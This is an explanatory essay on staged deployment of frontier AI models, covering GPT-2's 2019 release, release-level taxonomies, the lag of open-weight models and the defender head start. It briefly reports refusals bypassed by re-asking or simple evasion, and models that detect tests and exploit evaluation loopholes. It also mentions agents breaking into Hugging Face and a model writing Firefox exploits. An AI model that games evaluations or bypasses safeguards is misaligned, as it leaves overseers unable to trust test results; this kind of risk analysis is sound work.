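# Staged deployment of frontier AI models, and whether restraint shifts risk to other developers

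## How frontier models reach users

Staged deployment is the release of a frontier artificial intelligence (AI) model in steps. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The developer gives the model to a few users first, or gives it to everyone with some abilities held back, and says publicly that it is doing so. Several companies restricted their strongest models this way in 2026. The best-known case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at breaking into software. Whether such restraint makes anyone safer depends a good deal on what the developer can still withdraw after each step and how soon someone else can offer the same capabilities.

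### From training to general availability

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a model as layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. During training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that producing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. This is one reason so few companies work at the frontier.

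The developer then trains the raw model further so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Stopping is technically easy at this point. The developer can halt the run, retrain the model or leave it unreleased, but it loses the money already spent, and its rivals may advance in the meantime.

The company's own staff usually get the model first and use it to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment draws less attention than a public launch, but it already carries some of the risk. A model with access to company systems can damage them, and if someone steals the weights, the developer cannot recover them or switch off the stolen copy.

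Meanwhile, staff and outside testers, sometimes including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measure what the model can do in dangerous fields and try to get round the safeguards that limit its misuse. The developer publishes the results in a system card, a test report that normally comes out with the model. When outsiders cannot inspect a model, the system card is often the most detailed public account, and it is written by the company selling the model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the tests can miss a dangerous ability.

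A company's response to a worrying test result should follow from its frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards or pauses to levels of dangerous capability. If tests show that a model can do a certain harmful thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, but they released the models with additional safeguards.

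A limited preview may come next, in which selected customers or researchers use the model on the developer's servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, and notes that a developer who both selects the users and hosts the model can revoke their access. However, users can share passwords or screens, and the developer will not always know.

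At general availability, any ordinary customer can use the model. The developer can still tighten the filters, ban accounts, cap the number of requests or take the model offline, although by this stage paying customers may have built products on it and will object. But the developer cannot recover anything the model has already produced, including working code, lists of software flaws, and answers that a rival has collected to train its own model, a practice known as distillation.

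### Hosted access and open weights

All of this control depends on hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's servers and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Hosting lets the developer combine several safeguards: refusals trained into the model, filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Developers combine them because no single safeguard is reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

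Some developers instead publish a model's weights for anyone to download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the advantages of these open-weight models. An organisation can run one without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and rely on its copy, since nobody else can alter or retire it. Safety researchers also need weights for some of their experiments. Solaiman adds that closed release concentrates power in the few firms rich enough to build such systems.

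Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never take them back. It also loses the control over access that monitoring, filters and bans require, and AISI describes the loss of these safeguards as permanent. The model still has its trained refusals, but users with the weights can often remove them easily. Sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple evasion techniques got round the safeguards of another Chinese open-weight model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with the other model's developer. Their finding about weak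 refusals is easier to accept than the favourable comparison with Claude, because AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An open-weight developer can also release in steps, but only until it publishes the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai at first gave its model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the end of October, anyone could download it. Weights can also become public earlier than the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

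### Dual use

Developers cannot easily train a model to help only with harmless work, because many valuable skills are dual use, meaning they serve both good and bad ends. For example, a maintainer who wants to repair a software flaw and an attacker who wants to write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break into a system) must both find the flaw first, and most of their work is the same.

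*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes these fixes in Firefox's code some time before the update reaches users. The researchers gave the model fixes from that interval. It worked out the flaw behind each fix and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only has to load a web page, and the attacker can then read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

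Refusing all such work would shut out the people who make repairs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Largely because of that uncertainty, developers have started to choose which users get the riskiest abilities, as well as which requests to refuse.

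### How close the competitors are

The gap between US companies depends on which ones are compared. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150 and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Of the models released by the beginning of August 2026, Anthropic's best scored 162.5 and OpenAI's best 161.7, a difference well within the margin of error of about three points either way. Google's best scored 154.6, Meta's 154.3 and xAI's 153.9. OpenAI had passed that level in December 2025, so the models that Meta and xAI released in July were about seven months behind OpenAI. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, higher than the best models from Google, Meta and xAI, though the margins of error overlap.

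The field looks closer when models are rated by human votes. Anthropic led the Arena leaderboard in March 2026 with 1,503 points, and xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of it, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). As in chess ratings, a 22-point lead means the higher-rated model should win about 53% of the time. But voters choose which of two answers they prefer, so the ratings are weak evidence of which models could build an exploit.

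Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models in time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November, and the lag had grown to 93 days by December because time had passed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* makes a similar comparison for hacking skill alone, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists that finding alongside older ones for general ability.

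| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 93 days; 177 days for the best US model |

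The rows use different tests and different models, so they do not show a trend. In AISI's own series, the gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* predicts that the Chinese lag will reach as much as nine months, because US controls on chips have tightened and American labs have made distillation harder. Chinese progress does seem to owe a lot to following American work closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to draw on.

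The table may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, and warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His method therefore leaves out models in limited preview, which are the models in dispute.

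A single test can also understate the lag. Axios reported in August that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, yet on Barry's broader measure it was half a year behind the closed frontier. A reasonable estimate of the lag behind publicly available models is a few months to somewhat over half a year, though the upper end is less certain than the lower.

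### The two arguments

The case for staged deployment is that limited early use reveals problems while the developer can still correct or withdraw the model. Staged deployment also gives defenders time to prepare, for instance by patching software, before attackers can get a comparable model without the same safeguards.

Critics of staged deployment object that one developer's restraint moves the risk elsewhere, because users, influence and attackers go to a less careful rival a few months behind. Some add that the caution is really marketing or a way to protect a market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts a version of the worry about slowing development. In a passage quoted at the start of Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

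## What staged deployment means

Staged deployment, in the strict sense, means releasing a model in steps that widen access or abilities, where what the developer learns at one step can change or stop the next. Companies and their critics often use the term more loosely. A developer that first offers a new model to fifty customers may be looking for dangers or may be short of servers, and the announcement can read the same either way.

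Three tests help tell such cases apart. The first is whether the developer announces the steps. People who must prepare, such as software maintainers, need to know what is coming, and outsiders cannot hold a company to a plan it hasn't published. The second is whether each step yields information about possible harm, since otherwise the developer is only waiting. The third is whether that information can stop the next step. A developer that widens access on a fixed date, whatever early users find, is following a launch schedule.

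### What a developer can hold back

Developers can stage a release in several ways, often at once. They can start with a small version of a model and publish stronger ones later, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. They can also offer the full model from the start, but only to selected users. Solaiman calls this gating and treats it as a separate choice from how people reach the model. Gating is less reliable when the selected users can download the model, because researchers tend to share copies with other researchers they know.

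A developer can release some of a model's functions later than others. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 only through its own interface, then seven months later opened an API that let programmers build the generator into their own products. A developer can also hold back fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data, sometimes for harmful work. Scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep going through a long task, is harder to hold back because users usually write their own. The developer can make this difficult for a while by offering the model only in an app or by capping the number of requests.

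A developer can start with strict safeguards and loosen them over time. OpenAI capped how much outside users could generate through DALL·E 2's API, and Solaiman notes that a developer can relax such a cap for applications it has cleared as safe. A developer can also sell one model with two levels of safeguards, the looser one for vetted customers. A developer that plans to publish the weights should do so last, because that is the only step it cannot reverse.

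Solaiman's six levels put the main options in order of openness. The examples are language and image models from 2018 to 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement and chosen samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each stage | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
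| Cloud or API | Use from the customer's own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, the training data and everything else | BLOOM |

Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a way of moving from one level to another, while the other levels describe how much access outsiders have at a given moment. Anyone can download GPT-2 today, for example, and Solaiman lists it as staged only because she sorts systems by how their developers first released them.

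Under Solaiman's definition, the developer also releases the system over "a predetermined amount of time" and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms. A fixed timetable is hard to combine with stopping when the findings are bad. It is better to let the length of each interval depend on what the developer finds. Solaiman's remarks on timing suggest this too, since she says there is no standard interval and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

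The term was more exact in 2019, when it meant publishing the weights of a weaker model before those of a stronger one and using the time between to find problems. Solaiman's timeline shows that after GPT-2, developers more often closed or limited access to their language models, especially large ones. Without published weights, "staged release" came to mean little more than starting with few users and fixing what went wrong. The term no longer specified which users would come first, which functions they would have, or what findings would change the plan. This vagueness did little harm in 2024, because few releases advanced the frontier much and models had not yet shown clear signs of dangerous abilities. It matters more once a single release can give strangers a capability they could not get elsewhere.

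### GPT-2

GPT-2 is still the best-documented staged release of a language model. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, including the weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. It also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

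OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not say that larger versions would follow.

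Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the next day that academics who work on language processing had reacted mostly with hostility, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported withholding the full model, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

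OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger model. It said this approach would give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects of each stage. At the same time, OpenAI gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research. It justified the May release partly on the grounds that it believed many other groups could already train a model that strong. Other developers' progress therefore influenced how quickly OpenAI released its models from early on.

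| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text written by GPT-2 |

OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so older accounts give different numbers. The technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the time between releases allowed OpenAI to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

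### What the partners found

Four universities and institutes studied the larger models. Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had first selected the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, though it released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

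By November, Cornell had credibility scores out of ten for three model sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI wrote that the last increase seemed small and made it more inclined to release the full model. Comparing the full model with the 774-million model was reasonable, because the smaller one was already public. But a developer that compares each version only with the one before can approve a large change in small steps. Here the final step added 0.19 points, while the two steps after May together added 0.84.

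The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each, which showed that extremists could use GPT-2 this way but not that any had. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after the model was fine-tuned.

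Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, the company had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds, about five out of every six articles it flags will have been written by people. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgment and data about where a text came from.

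### The replications

Other groups could also build GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five that had replicated the model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes replications in Munich and at Brown University. Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the GPT-2 model OpenAI was holding back.

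Some of these groups held back as well. According to OpenAI, the software company Hugging Face explicitly adopted a similar staged approach, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did the same with their text generator, GROVER. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a language model as large as the full GPT-2.

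That had changed by November, when OpenAI published the full model, because others had already released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By then, withholding GPT-2 did little to stop people from getting this kind of text generator. Withholding it in the earlier months had given people some time, but it is hard to say how much anyone used that time beyond the partners' studies.

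### The argument over what GPT-2 proved

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, gives a new account of the episode. It says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people at intellectual work in general) to arrive as a sudden jump, and so thought the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it did with GPT-2. OpenAI now expects gradual progress, in which a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one.

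OpenAI calls this principle iterative deployment. It is meant to help the company learn about safety and misuse from real use, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit from AI. The company accepts that lessons from older models may not apply to new ones, and it tests its models both before and after release.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of GPT-2. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his view that the 2019 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts thanked it for its caution. He denied that any of this rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He also feared OpenAI was concluding that it should hold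 back only if it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger and, in his words, "otherwise, just keep shipping".

Brundage co-wrote both the February announcement and the May update, so he was defending his own work. But the 2019 documents mostly support him, because the dangers they list are spam, fake news and impersonation, none of which depends on AGI arriving suddenly or at all. The February post also gives OpenAI's version some support. It describes the decision as an early attempt at publication rules that the field would eventually need, so OpenAI was practising for stronger systems, though that doesn't mean it expected them to appear overnight.

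The wording of the 2025 post seems to have changed. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model", while the version on OpenAI's site says the company "initially didn't release" it. The word "initially" is a partial concession to Brundage's point, because OpenAI published the full model within nine months, which makes it a poor example of withholding.

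The lack of known misuse by November 2019 does not show whether OpenAI was too cautious. Perhaps GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. That would fit OpenAI's view that misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable. But the full model had only just become public, and quiet misuse of the smaller versions would have been hard to spot.

### What staged deployment is not

People easily confuse staged deployment with related practices, as they did with GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI's decision looked like permanent withholding, and much of the criticism treated it that way. A developer that withholds a model permanently has no next stage to prepare for, though it may still study the model privately. Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher were closed in this sense when Solaiman drew up her scale.

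In a plain delay, the developer still releases the model, but nobody outside the company uses it before the release. The delay gives the developer time to improve its filters, and gives defenders time to prepare if they know about it. Nolan's description of staged deployment is wider and includes a release that starts with a small group of internal testers. By that description, almost every launch would count, because a company's staff nearly always use a model first. It makes more sense to count stages from the first outside users, who are likely to try things the staff did not think of.

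A commercial beta test more closely resembles staged deployment. Selected customers try an unfinished product and report faults, and their reports sometimes delay the launch. But a beta test typically checks whether the product works and whether people will pay for it, and a model that is excellent at breaking into computers could pass both checks. A beta test becomes staged deployment when the developer also looks for harm and is prepared to hold the model back if it finds any.

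Iterative deployment is the hardest term to distinguish from staged deployment, partly because GPT-2's release fits both descriptions. The usual difference is that in staged deployment, lessons from the first users affect who gets the same model next. In iterative deployment, a company may give a model to everyone on the first day and apply the lessons to later safeguards and the next model. GPT-2's four sizes were both separate models and stages of one release, so Brundage could reasonably call the release an early case of iterative deployment.

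The objections to iterative deployment mostly concern this wide first exposure. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. His objection would also apply to a staged release with a careless first step.

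The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, companies should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. If MIRI is right about the danger, staged deployment does not help much, because it begins only after someone has built the system.

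OpenAI's doctrine does allow staging, but as an exception to its normal practice of wide release. The 2025 post says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, the company may limit it to trusted users, run it in constrained environments, or release only tools the model has developed. Nolan notes that the post never uses the term, but limiting a model to trusted users is a common first step in a staged deployment.

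A company can also learn from a release and reverse it without staging. Meta published a demonstration of its language model Galactica and took it down within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. But because the demonstration had been open to the public from the start, Meta's only remaining option was to withdraw it.

### Three cases against the tests

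The GPT-2 release meets the test of announced steps only from May 2019. Before that, the public knew of one small model and OpenAI's promise to discuss the matter again. The release clearly meets the information test, though much of what OpenAI learned came from partners with private access to the larger models. People used the smaller public models to build a website where anyone could try them, a code-completion tool and other applications, but this use produced little evidence about harm. OpenAI may therefore have learned more about the dangers from sharing the model privately with researchers than from the public stages.

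It is less certain that the findings could have stopped the next release of GPT-2, because the evidence for this is OpenAI's own word. OpenAI said in August that a partner's results or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan to release the full model. The partners then showed that the model could produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI's detector fell short of the company's own standard, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. That may have been the right decision, given the larger models already in circulation. OpenAI had published a list of the factors it considered but no threshold for any of them, so nobody knows what result would have been bad enough to stop the release.

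Stable Diffusion fails it for a different reason. Stability AI could have used the hosted step to find and fix problems before it published the weights. For example, Solaiman reports that the model's safety filter mainly blocked sexual content and let through violence and gore. But the weights leaked after 12 days, and she thinks serious research on social effects takes longer than that. After the leak, Stability AI could not have kept the weights from the public, whatever problems it found. A developer that stages access to a model has to be able to secure what it hasn't yet released.

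A preview may be small only because the developer lacks servers. Solaiman mentions that limits on use protect computing infrastructure as well as preventing abuse, so the same cap can serve either purpose. If a company admits a thousand customers in the first month and ten thousand in the second, and publishes this schedule, it meets the announcement criterion. It will also learn something about misuse if it monitors the accounts, as most hosts do. But it widens access when it has enough chips, even if they arrive early and it has not yet read the reports from the first month. The preview may still do some good, since fewer people have the model for a while, but the company has not made wider access depend on safety.

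A developer can limit a preview out of both caution and a shortage of servers, and a government may impose a preview that the developer would not have chosen. A developer can most easily show that caution is one of its motives by stating beforehand what it will measure during the preview and what result would delay wider release.

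## How releasing in stages is meant to lower risk

A limited release can lower risk in four ways. The developer can learn about a model's faults from real use, and those faults harm fewer people in the meantime. Defenders can use the model before attackers have a comparable one, and institutions get time to change their rules and habits. A single preview rarely does all of this well. For example, if the only early users are a few security firms, they may repair a lot of software while the developer learns almost nothing about misuse.

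### Learning from limited use

Real use turns up faults that tests miss, partly because a model's failures are hard to predict. Bengio and colleagues describe current AI abilities as "jagged". Leading systems can answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long task. Customers come across such failures while doing their jobs, without having to think of them in advance as a tester would.

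How much use a developer needs depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a model causes a certain harm in a fraction p of its uses, and one use does not affect the next. A single use then goes well with a chance of 1 − p, and n uses all go well with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs once in a million uses, the chance that it appears at least once is about 10% after 100,000 uses, 63% after a million, and about 95% after three million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/p uses, where p is the probability of harm per use. Fifty organisations that each send the model 1,000 requests a day would reach three million in sixty days, but five would need more than a year and a half.

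By the same formula, if 100,000 uses pass without the harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 33,000. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them made one request, a harm at that rate would occur about 21,000 times a week. A clean preview of this size is therefore a good reason to admit more users, but not to admit everyone.

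Staged release relies on somebody noticing the harm. If users and monitors catch only one case in ten, the developer needs ten times as many uses to detect the same number of cases. Some harms also surface late, such as a weakness in code that the model wrote for a customer months earlier.

The calculation also assumes that early users resemble later ones. That is roughly true for accidents, since a model asked to tidy a folder may delete the wrong files whether the user is a vetted bank or a student. It isn't true for deliberate misuse, because vetting is supposed to keep out the people who would attempt it. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would use the model for fraud. If the vetting works, no preview customers would, so their requests won't show what fraudsters would do, however many requests they make. The rate of misuse also isn't steady, because once someone posts a wording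 that gets past the filters, thousands of others can use it the same day.

Developers can ask some partners to play the attacker. This shows what an attacker could do, but not how many people will try or how persistent they will be. OpenAI's partners faced this limit in their work on GPT-2 and extremist propaganda.

Even with a good estimate of a risk, a developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe safety engineering as a loop in which engineers identify risks, apply measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They consider that judgement arguably the hardest step for general-purpose AI, because it is partly moral. In older industries, engineers can sometimes look up an acceptable value in a technical standard that lawmakers have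 approved. AI developers have no such standard, so a company could measure a rate of harm precisely during a preview and still have no agreed way to decide whether to continue the release.

### Limiting the damage

Releasing a model to a small audience first limits how often an undiscovered fault does harm. Suppose a model causes some harm once in 100,000 uses, and the developer takes ten days to notice and fix it. The harm would occur about five times before the fix in a preview with 50,000 uses a day, compared with about 5,000 times after a general launch with 50 million uses a day.

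The same cap on use unavoidably slows learning. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harm at least once, a developer must allow enough uses to expect three cases of it. Three deleted folders are acceptable if that means finding the fault before millions of people have the model, but three attempts to start an epidemic are not. Waiting to see what happens in the preview would be reckless for harms of that size, so the developer has to rely on tests, expert advice and safeguards before any outsider gets access.

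When one user could do most of the damage, who has access matters more than how many people do. A preview limited to a thousand customers is no protection if one of them belongs to a terrorist group. Vetting users therefore protects against the worst misuse better than limiting their number. But a developer that vets its preview users well will see little misuse during the preview, so it will know little about attackers when it opens the model to the public.

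The size of the next step also matters. After n uses without a harm, a stage with ten times as many uses could still produce about thirty cases if the true rate is as high as is plausible given the clean record. A stage with twice as many uses could produce about six. Several moderate steps are therefore safer than a small preview followed by a launch to everyone, if the developer reviews the results between steps and can cut off access quickly.

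### A head start for defenders

Defenders have a head start if they can use a capability before attackers get a comparable one. After the argument over GPT-2, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing risky AI research helps attackers more than defenders, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. In a limited preview, unlike in publication, the developer chooses who gets the model, but the factors Shevlane and Dafoe list also determine how much a head start helps defenders.

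Attackers gain little from a release if they would have got the same knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Attackers also gain little if they can't understand or apply what they find. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but unable to discover it. Who falls into that zone depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight helps strong teams that had nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help people who could not afford the training. A hosted model that writes a working exploit on request takes even less skill to use.

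Withholding a model may do little against a state that employs its own AI researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this possibility but warn against judging a release by the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the common argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible way to set a norm, but defenders planning repairs cannot ignore other developers. The defenders' head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model from anyone, and open-weight developers are only months behind.

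Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and might well discover a threat to its platform on its own. Early access should make more difference to a volunteer who maintains a widely used program and has no frontier model. But that volunteer may also have the least time to read a long list of reported flaws. The head start works only if enough people are available to find a fix, an effective fix exists, and it reaches the systems at risk.

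Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically over the internet. Repairs to a website take effect at once. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in five months. If maintainers find a flaw in the first month of a preview, repair it in the second and get most users to update in the third, they have two months to spare. If the developer first keeps the model to itself for three months, the maintainers finish a month too late. Anthropic chose a favourable case for a head start when it gave software maintainers early use of Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing.

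Even here, some systems take much longer to update, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, as in the Firefox experiment. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that software has a constant supply of flaws. A head start lets defenders deal with those the model can find now, but programmers will keep introducing new ones.

A few months of warning help defenders much less against a biological threat than against a software flaw. If a model can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, defenders with early access may learn which threat to prepare for, but they still have to develop a vaccine, produce it and persuade people to take it. They may fail at the first step, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, for which there is still no vaccine. An attacker needs only one method that works. The developer therefore does better to keep the ability from the public for as long as it can, though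 Shevlane and Dafoe allow that publication may be worthwhile if scientists can develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time.

Sometimes a fix exists but spreads slowly. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, building by building. In other cases, knowledge of the attack is almost useless for defence. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, knowing how to design a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

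These differences make it hard to apply another field's waiting time to AI models. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. A month is reasonable when a vendor can write a patch in that time, but we can infer little from that about how long platforms and readers need to prepare for machine-written text.

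### Time for institutions to adapt

Some dangers can't be patched in software and require people to change how they work. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. It worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, which is nearly always a useful habit. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls, pay for the computing and tolerate false alarms about real people. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Researchers who built the text generator GROVER found that when a detector removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of the new articles.

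Many misuses of AI exploit social habits of this kind, so Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Some defenders therefore need a longer head start from staged deployment than the time it takes to patch software.

A bank that wants to protect itself from cloned voices can require staff to call back on a known number before they transfer money. To do this, it needs only a credible warning of what the model can do and when the public will have it, not access to the model. Institutions therefore benefit mainly from the announcement, and a secret preview gives them no time to prepare. But a general warning that people should trust less of what they see and hear may also lead them to stop believing things that are true.

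Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm first. A staged release can ease the dilemma a little by producing some evidence while few people have the model, but it rarely lasts long enough for legislation. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, note that the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and that the codes of practice to guide developers were due by May 2025. A preview of two or three months may be enough for a bank to change its telephone rules or for a regulator to issue a warning, but a parliament would need much more notice. Institutions also don't have to use the time to prepare. Of the benefits claimed for staging, giving them this time is the hardest to demonstrate,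 because institutions change for many reasons and seldom record which warning prompted them.

### How experts rated staged deployment

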